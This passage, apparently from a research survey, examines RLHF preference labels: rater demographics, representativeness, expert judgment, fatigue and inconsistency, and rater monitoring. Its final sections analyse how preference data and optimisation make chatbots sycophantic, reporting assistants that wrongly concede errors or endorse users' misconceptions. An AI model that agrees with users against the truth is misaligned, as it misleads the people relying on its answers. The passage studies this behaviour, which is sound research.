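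The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. The researchers had written the options to bring out differences in values, and the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. Still, the lack of variety in models' answers is a problem for collecting labels. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably help.

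The researchers instructed one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The set then included a traditional answer 60% of the time and a security-minded one 53% of the time. They also used this instruction to generate new answers to requests from PRISM, and compared these with PRISM's original answers as training data. Four common ways of adapting a model all did poorly at teaching it any of the four values from the original answers, even though these came from 21 different models. All four worked substantially better with the more varied answers from a single model.

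The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so developers can see how opinion divides rather than just one person's choice. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing, giving some of the reasons that an ordinary preference label omits.

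### How much demographics explain

Balancing a pool by age, gender and ethnicity assumes that these traits are related to how people judge answers. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the two are related. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated short texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, and trained three versions of a language model to predict each person's ratings. They gave the first version only the text, the second the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, and the third the text and an identification number for the rater.

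For new texts judged by raters the model had already seen, demographic traits improved the predictions a little, and the rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For raters the model had never seen, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

These two results seem to conflict, since traits that help with familiar raters should also help with new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues explain this by showing that most of the gain came from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman over 60 with a doctorate, her description identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits from it. The traits brought no consistent gain for raters with common combinations.

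Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, also found little difference between groups, in a task closer to what chatbots do. They wrote 2,262 dilemmas of the kind people bring to a chatbot, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies. For each dilemma, ten people chose the better of two actions. The 550 raters came mostly from the United States and Britain. The table shows how often members of each group chose the action that expressed a given trait.

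| Trait expressed | US | England | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 48% | 51% | 47% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% | 41% | 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% |

These averages could hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose younger people favour assertiveness at work and restraint with family, and older people favour the reverse. Over an equal number of work and family dilemmas, both groups would choose the assertive action half the time while disagreeing about every case. The table shows that no group is much more assertive or empathetic overall, but not that the groups agree on what to do in each case. It also provides little evidence about people in the rest of the world.

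Other researchers have found clear differences between groups. Orlikowski and colleagues cite studies of toxicity, hate speech and political ideology in which a rater's background affected the labels. The effects seem strongest when a text concerns the rater's own group, such as when gay and transgender people rate homophobic comments. The kind of task therefore explains part of the conflicting findings, because a slur can mean something different to the people it targets, while few people's identities are at stake in whether an email is polite.

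The task cannot explain all of the conflicting results, because some of them come from the same data. Orlikowski and colleagues used politeness and offensiveness ratings from a dataset created by Pei and Jurgens, who had reported differences between demographic groups. A real difference between groups can still be of little use for predicting individuals. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large, call a comment offensive. A majority vote would give opposite verdicts in the two groups, but guessing each person's verdict from their group would still be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% if the group were ignored. The group would account for only 4% of the variation in verdicts.

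A gap that large on every text would have improved the predictions for unfamiliar raters, so the gaps in these datasets are probably smaller or limited to certain texts. The evidence is also mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss an earlier study of offensive language by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographic traits predicted ratings better than rater identity did. A study of sexist language found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. This would fit the Turkish experiment, where officers' stereotypes about women predicted their decisions much better than their gender did.

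Developers can reasonably use demographic traits to check whether a pool of raters leaves out people who might judge certain subjects differently. But these traits are a poor guide to what a particular user wants, and a few of that user's own choices are likely to be more informative.

### What a representative pool can fix

A representative pool of raters corrects errors caused by overcounting some groups. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 35, and 60% of them prefer an informal answer, compared with 30% of older users. Across all users, 45% prefer it. But if 80% of the raters are under 35, they will choose the informal answer in 54% of the labels, and the reward model will learn to favour it even though most users don't.

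The developer could recruit more older raters or give each older rater's choices four times the weight of a younger rater's. Either would bring the figure back to 45%, but only if the older raters are typical of older users. That is doubtful if the raters do online tasks for a living. A pool matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity can still differ from the population in income, politics or religion.

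The 45% who prefer the informal answer still lose. As the arithmetic of pooling showed, strong optimisation can give nearly everyone the answer that only a modest majority prefers. A representative pool ensures that the answer most users prefer wins the vote, but a group that makes up 2% of users will supply only about 2% of the labels. A sample of 300 will include about six of its members, too few to show reliably what the group wants. A developer who wants to learn about small groups must recruit more of their members than a representative sample would contain, and then decide how much their choices should count.

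Taubenfeld and colleagues show that finished models reflect little of people's disagreement. In dilemmas that divided raters almost evenly, each of the 25 models tested usually recommended the same action every time, with average agreement across repeated answers above 91%. Ten models from different families also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time on average, so switching to another chatbot would seldom give a user the other view. The experiment doesn't show that preference training caused this uniformity. The researchers also told the models to commit to one action, so the models couldn't set out both sides. The researchers don't argue that a chatbot should divide its advice in the same proportions as the public.

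### When to ask experts instead

A representative pool of raters shows what people prefer, which is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Suppose two answers give different doses of a medicine. Three in ten people know which dose is right, and the rest pick the answer that reads better. If the wrong answer reads better, 70% of the labels from a representative pool will be wrong. Adding raters would not reduce that share, so asking one pharmacist would be more useful.

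Developers have long chosen some raters for what they know. Lodoen and Orchard mention bilingual raters for translation, minimum educational requirements, and one project that relied on a "super group" of raters who often agreed with experts. The PRISM survey supports this practice on democratic grounds. Nearly all of its participants wanted factual answers, though they disagreed about much else, so giving factual questions to people who can answer them serves what the wider public says it wants. Expertise gives less authority on matters of taste or value. For example, a doctor knows more than a patient about a treatment's side effects, but not about which ones the patient would rather live with.

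Experts also have biases, and experience removes only some of them. In the Turkish experiment, officers with about 20 years of experience no longer demanded more guarantors from women in industries where many women work. In industries dominated by men, experience made little difference, and the strength of an officer's stereotypes mattered more. The Italian and Spanish committees consisted entirely of professors, and women still qualified slightly less often than men with similar records. Selecting raters because they agree with experts would carry such shared errors into the labels and make the labels look more reliable.

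Representation and expertise can also overlap, because belonging to a group can give a person knowledge that others lack. If Frame and colleagues are right, minority loan officers were better at judging minority applicants because they understood something that other equally qualified officers missed. Similarly, a speaker of African American English may recognise a friendly joke that another rater would mark as offensive. That speaker is the better judge of what the words mean, whatever share of the population they represent.

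Many answers have some parts that experts should judge and others that users should judge. For example, a reply about a medicine might give the wrong dose, and some people might find its tone cold. A developer could have pharmacists check the dose and a broad sample of users judge the tone, then combine the two sets of labels in one reward. Neither set shows how much warmth is worth a small loss of precision, so somebody must still decide that.

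## Fatigue, haste and judgments that do not repeat

A rater who knows enough to judge well may still judge the same item differently on another day, because people tire, hurry and change their minds. The training data contains only the choice they made at the time.

Inconsistent judgments do more harm when the changes consistently favor one kind of answer. Suppose a rater who saw the same two answers many times would choose A 80% of the time. Any two of her labels would match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a reward model can still learn the 80% rate from enough labels like these. If she picks the shorter answer whenever she is tired, however, extra labels will also teach the reward model to favor shorter answers.

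### Parole rulings before and after a meal

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the best-known evidence that fatigue affects official decisions. The researchers examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges who stopped twice a day to eat. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none by the end, then returned to about 65% after each break. The researchers suggested that making many decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

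This explanation requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, asked people involved in the hearings and learned that the two were related. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

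*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) gives another explanation for the drop. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session mostly with refusals. Glöckner's simulations suggested that this could produce a good part of the drop without any fatigue. Judges may well become harsher as they tire, but the fall from 65% to almost zero is a poor estimate of how much harsher they become.

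Either explanation is a problem for a developer who trains on such rulings. If fatigue leads judges to refuse suitable prisoners, the labels understate how many deserve parole. If the order of cases explains the pattern, a model given only the time of the hearing will learn to count a late slot against the prisoner. A court could find out which explanation is true by assigning cases to time slots at random.

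### Reading in a hurry

Recruiters often decide quickly. Li, Raymond and Bergman cite a study in which recruiters hiring software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV, and suggest that time pressure may worsen bias by making people use unreliable shortcuts. They also cite research in eastern Europe in which hiring managers paid less attention to CVs with Roma-sounding names.

Neither study shows what the same recruiters would have decided with five minutes per CV. But haste probably biases decisions toward rejection, because recruiters reject most candidates by default. A recruiter who overlooks a candidate's best qualification will tend to reject that candidate, and if recruiters skim one group's CVs more than another's, they will overlook more good candidates in the first group.

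Raters also leave text unread. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare chatbot answers on a screen that kept the text blurred until the mouse passed over it. Participants skipped more words towards the end of an answer. They also skipped more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose, about 22 on average compared with 16. Raters are therefore probably more likely to miss a false statement in the last paragraph than in the first.

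Reading speed was a poor guide to label quality. Raters who disagreed with each other read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315), and both groups read about the same share of the text. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers also disagreed more often. Slow reading may mean that the choice was close. If so, a developer who discards the fastest labels will mostly lose easy comparisons. Each participant judged only ten pairs, so the experiment can't show how people read after several hours of rating.

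### Labelling over days and weeks

There is very little direct evidence on how fatigue affects preference labels. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, of which only 56 reported whether the same annotator gave the same label at different times. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the paper measured this either. The closest experiments use other kinds of label.

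In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students spent about ten weeks judging whether 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, were positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over time, two of the students more often gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as labelling on autopilot. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of that speedup came well before agreement dropped.

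Fatigue is only one possible cause. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Labelling was more spread out in time for the later batches, partly because of tests and deadlines. The researchers think that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and a similar sense of where the borderline lies. The students were also at the same university, so those who labelled a tweet within a minute of one another may have been sitting together, and could have agreed on wrong answers. The researchers recommend giving each batch a short, fixed period and watching for long runs of one label, but they did not test either measure.

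*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) contains a better test of whether labels shift in one direction. Two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. The first kept the same label on 61 repeats and the second on 67. The first changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, while the second changed to it twice and never away. Neither result is statistically significant, but the test was weak, since even the first annotator's seven changes to or from "annoying" would all have had to go the same way to be significant at the 5% level.

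The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another labelled on a different day, but stayed flat within each batch. A developer who looked only for decline within a session would have missed this shift.

Earlier items can also affect how annotators score later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, who was scoring how subjective texts were, noticed that they gave lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. A developer can stop this from favouring particular texts by giving each annotator the texts in a different random order.

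### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few retests of preference labels. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
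|---|---|
| One answer much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| One answer slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The sample is small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and they are not fully independent because the same ten people made them. The difference between strong and weak preferences is in the expected direction but could also be chance. The researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test their models.

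The rater at the start of this section, with her steady 80% preference for A, would repeat her own choice exactly 68% of the time, so a rate of 68% doesn't mean that raters were choosing at random a third of the time. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. The result does limit what a reward model can achieve, since no model could predict that rater's individual choices more than 80% of the time.

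People can be more consistent on other tasks. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first, though that is a wide margin on a five-point scale. Different annotators agreed much less with each other about overall similarity. Their disagreement therefore seems to come largely from lasting differences between people, which asking the same people again would not remove.

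### Similar questions, different scores

Most preference datasets cannot support a retest because no rater labels the same pair twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for near-repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, participants rated chatbot answers on a slider, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harm in requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

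Both figures probably overstate how often people change their minds. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, which may be why raters scored them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at what they describe as the same cut-offs, and do not explain the difference.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests. In four of them, the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, one request asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details the school keeps. The researchers' breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" differences went in the direction they expected. The three pairs they judged equivalent are better evidence of inconsistency.

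| Subject of the two requests | Average harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores a lot, but the changes almost cancelled out. For the reactor, the changes mostly went in one direction, so one wording scored about 15 points higher than the other. One person gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. A model trained on the averages would learn little from the unstable app scores, but it would learn that the wording of the reactor request matters. Three pairs of requests are too few to show which pattern is more common.

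Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the inconsistent pairs in PRISM to 44 in which the message, the answer and the model were identical. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the pairs to raters having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to an unsettled opinion.

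These cases can't be used to estimate how often raters are inconsistent, because the researchers selected them for having different scores. Some raters may also have seen both answers at once, since after the opening message PRISM shows two answers from the same model side by side, and these could occasionally be identical. One of the 44 pairs is a long reply to a thank-you for investment advice, which a participant is unlikely to have received twice in separate conversations. Scoring identical answers 100 and 50 on one screen would still be odd, but it would not show that the rater's opinion had changed.

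### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that less consistent raters tend to be more lenient. Here they used a different measure, based on a rater's scores for different requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variance of those scores by the variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores vary as much within a theme as they would in a random set. The more consistent raters, with ratios below the median, gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

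One objection is that people who score everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Dividing by each rater's own spread partly answers this, since someone who always scores between 95 and 100 has a low variance both within themes and overall. But it doesn't help when a rater reaches the top of the scale only on serious requests, as can happen when a strict rater scores every request 40 points higher than a lenient one, up to the limit of 100.

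| | Scores on a serious theme | Scores on a mild theme | Ratio, serious theme | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 60, 80, 100 | 0, 10, 20 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Strict rater | 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60 | 0 | 0.06 |

Even if both raters repeated every score perfectly, the measure would make the lenient one look less consistent. The top of the scale could therefore explain some, but not necessarily all, of the correlation. To test for a bias towards leniency, a researcher would need to show people the same requests twice and check whether their scores fell more often than they rose.

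The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so filtering out the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. The published figure probably comes from adding the other 11 requests, which gives 18.7%.

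Removing any half of the raters would change some verdicts, especially on requests that divide people evenly, and the simulation did not include a random half for comparison. The more consistent raters were also stricter, so keeping only them should change the verdict on some borderline requests to harmful, whatever made those raters consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

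### When raters make the same mistake

Individual lapses matter less if they are unrelated, but raters at the same company may share working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress could push whole groups of raters towards certain answers, such as those that offer immediate comfort, and propose an audit to test this hypothesis. Most of the evidence they cite on working conditions comes from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive posts. They found little direct evidence about preference raters, and no proof that workers carry stress from one kind of task to the other.

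Their calculation shows why a small shift would matter if it existed. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between a comforting answer and a practical one, but a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters who choose the comforting one 15 percentage points more often. The comforting answer then wins 53% of comparisons, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.12. If the starting model gave each answer half the time, training would raise the comforting answer's share to 65% at β = 5 and to 92% at β = 20.

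Shared conditions also reduce how much can be learned from a given number of raters. If n raters' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With 20 raters and a correlation of 0.2, this is 20/4.8, or about 4.

| Raters | Worth if independent | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
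| 20 | 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 200 | 18.3 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

Any number of raters is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent raters, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, because averaging cannot remove the error they share. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is five. Dividing the work among separate groups can raise it. Twenty raters in four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between groups, would be equivalent to about 11 independent raters. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so these numbers only illustrate what different values would imply.

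Correlated errors alone make an average less certain without pushing it in a known direction. The shift from 50% to 53% is a separate problem that would remain even if the stressed raters' errors were unrelated. High agreement among raters doesn't rule out either problem, since shared strain may be the reason they agree.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters will prefer comforting answers more strongly the longer they work with distressing material. Testing it requires company records of what each rater saw and when. Their proposed audit of public models would look for indirect signs, such as whether a model gives unusually strong reassurance to distressed users but not to people asking neutral questions. As they acknowledge, a company could have trained its model to do this on purpose, so a positive result would not identify the cause.

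### Repeats and bonuses

The usual way to monitor raters is to have an expert check some of their work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *How Humans Help LLMs* that this could take 100 to 500 checked labels per rater in three of the four preference datasets they examined. Most comparisons in those datasets were close, so even a careful rater would often disagree with the expert.

They propose giving raters some of the same comparisons twice. In their model, a rater judges carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. Even a careful rater may waver, which they represent with δ, so two labels for the same pair match with probability

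1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

A rater who always guesses will match their earlier answers half the time, while one who is careful on 90% of comparisons (η = 0.9) and rarely wavers (δ = 0.1) will match them about 90% of the time. The match rate depends only on the product η(1 − δ), so it can't be used to estimate η and δ separately. The 68% match rate in the three-day retest gives a product of 0.36, which could mean that raters were often careless or that they were careful but the choices were close. A developer could distinguish these explanations by giving the same pairs to trusted raters and measuring how often they change their minds.

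Repeats also fail to catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater is consistent without reading anything. An expert's check could catch this, so expert checks and repeats work better together than either does alone.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 extra labels at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of one rater's consistency. A rater whose answers match 80% of the time will usually get 13 to 19 matches, and one who guesses will usually get 6 to 14. The researchers also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms, and that it varied more by theme than by rater. A low match rate may therefore be a reason to rewrite the question before dismissing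 the rater.

A developer can pay raters according to these checks. Liu and colleagues compared a single bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the match rate. Under either scheme, the developer loses something because it can't observe effort directly. Liu and colleagues proved that as the number of checks n grows, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n with steadily rising pay, but only in proportion to about 1/√(n log n) with the single bonus. Four times as many checks would cut the loss to a quarter with steadily rising pay and to a little under half with the single bonus. The proof treats inconsistency as a lack of effort, so it doesn't cover raters who raise their match rate by remembering earlier choices or following a simple rule.

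*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeating comparisons lengthens the task and can make annotators more tired and careless. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes taking mood and fatigue into account when assigning tasks, but tests the idea on simulated annotators. A labelling company could test the effect of breaks on its raters more easily than a parole board could on its members. It could assign breaks at random, repeat the same comparisons before and after them, and see whether raters' choices become more stable or move towards a particular kind of answer.

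## When raters prefer agreement

If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the error is systematic. Rest and repeated questions won't correct it, because even alert, consistent raters share the preference. Training on their choices can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users it should have corrected or challenged.

Loan decisions rarely create this problem, because the bank uses the trained model's predictions and the labels don't reward pleasing the applicant. A rater, however, often plays the role of the user the model will later answer. A bank would have a similar problem if it trained its model on how satisfied applicants were with its decisions, because the model would learn to approve almost everyone.

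### The preference-data explanation

The usual explanation of sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. For each comparison, they had GPT-4 judge which of the two answers had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A feature was scored 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did. They then fitted a logistic regression,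 in the same form as a simple reward model, to predict the raters' choices from the 23 scores.

The weights show how much each feature mattered when the others stayed the same. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that a rater would choose a response, though not always the best. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so the labels rewarded both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

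To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote requests in which a user states one. They compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user against corrections with and without an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is partly due to how little the unexplained corrections offered. The researchers had also used another reward model to pick each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

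Crowd workers without internet access usually chose the correction with an explanation too, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Many of their mistakes were probably failures to spot a false argument, because these workers had not stated the misconceptions and had no pride to protect.

Optimising for the reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the selected answers less often adopted a user's wrong suggestion or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more closely to what the user liked. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed to this.

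### From a small lean to most of the answers

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when preference training increases sycophancy. Take a request that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it (A = 1) and those that correct it (A = 0). Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, can teach the reward model to favour agreement over correction. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer:

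B = average of ln[P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)].

The reward gap compares the scores that the reward model learns:

Δ = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers.

Both averages are over answers the starting model would give. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so B and Δ are equal. If the fit is imperfect, Shapira and colleagues prove that Δ is still positive when B is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

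The last step links rewards to behaviour. Since training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is its reward,

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr).

Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(βr). For weak optimisation, the share of answers that agree changes by roughly β × p(1 − p) × Δ, where p is that share before training.

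Suppose 30% of a model's answers to such a request agree with the user, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of pairs where only one answer agrees. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, from 0.43 to 3.25, so 76% of the trained model's answers agree.

| Agreeing answers win | Share that agree at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 20 |
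|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 14% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 96% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | over 99% |

The same training almost eliminates sycophancy if raters slightly prefer correction. Even when raters prefer agreement, training has little sycophancy to amplify if the model reliably detects the user's mistakes and its answers reflect this. If only 1% of its answers agreed with a mistaken user at first, a 60% win rate for agreement would raise that to 7% at β = 5.

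B depends on more than how often agreement wins. Suppose raters prefer agreeing answers 60% of the time over nine in ten corrections, but only 1% of the time over the remaining tenth, which explain the error unusually well. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all mixed comparisons, yet B is about −0.09 because raters so strongly prefer the excellent corrections.

Rare high-scoring answers can also reverse the effect as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 1% score 3. Corrections score higher on average, and at β = 0.5 agreement falls from 30% to 29%. At β = 5, nearly all the answers agree, because training has shifted towards the few that score 3. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would miss the increase in agreement.

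### Testing the rewards and correcting them

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and compared their average reward scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

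They also tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the rest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but these reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The total effect on a chatbot depends on how often users send each kind of prompt and how large the gaps are.

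The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a request is

λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among corrections. In the worked example, λ is about 0.4, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Because a separate penalty for every request would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all requests with false beliefs.

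The penalty is meant only to prevent an increase, so it leaves the original 30% in place. It also requires the developer to know which users are wrong and to detect agreement reliably. A detector could mistake a neutral answer for an endorsement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy when a reward model was used to choose among several answers.

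### Three datasets, three margins

Agreement can also be right. When a user says that Paris is the capital of France, a label that rewards agreement contains no error. The distinction between correct and mistaken agreement is central to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study of human preference data by Meta researchers.

They examined HH-RLHF, Community Alignment (the five-country dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected with deliberately varied answers) and public votes from Chatbot Arena. An AI grader identified the claims in users' messages, judged whether each was valid, and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority human judgment in 92% of 299 test cases.

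The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

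Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF fits this conclusion well, since its margin in favour of agreement is much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena does not fit, because its voters favoured agreeable answers most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid, which is the case that matters most for sycophancy.

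The overall margins also look small partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in many pairs, from 40% in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment. Without those ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the 60% in the worked example, where strong optimisation raised agreeing answers from a minority to a large majority. For invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer must have won at least 62% of comparisons, again excluding ties.

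Putting these percentages straight into the formula would be wrong, because the more agreeable answer may still have challenged the user, only less strongly. It may also have won for another reason, such as coming from a model that writes better, since Chatbot Arena usually pairs answers from different models. Sharma and colleagues used their other features to adjust for such differences, but these margins are not adjusted.

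Labels that reward agreement with valid claims are harmless if the model can tell valid claims from invalid ones. Otherwise, the model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training models on the three datasets. They suggest checking how much a dataset rewards agreement with each kind of claim, then rebalancing it before training.

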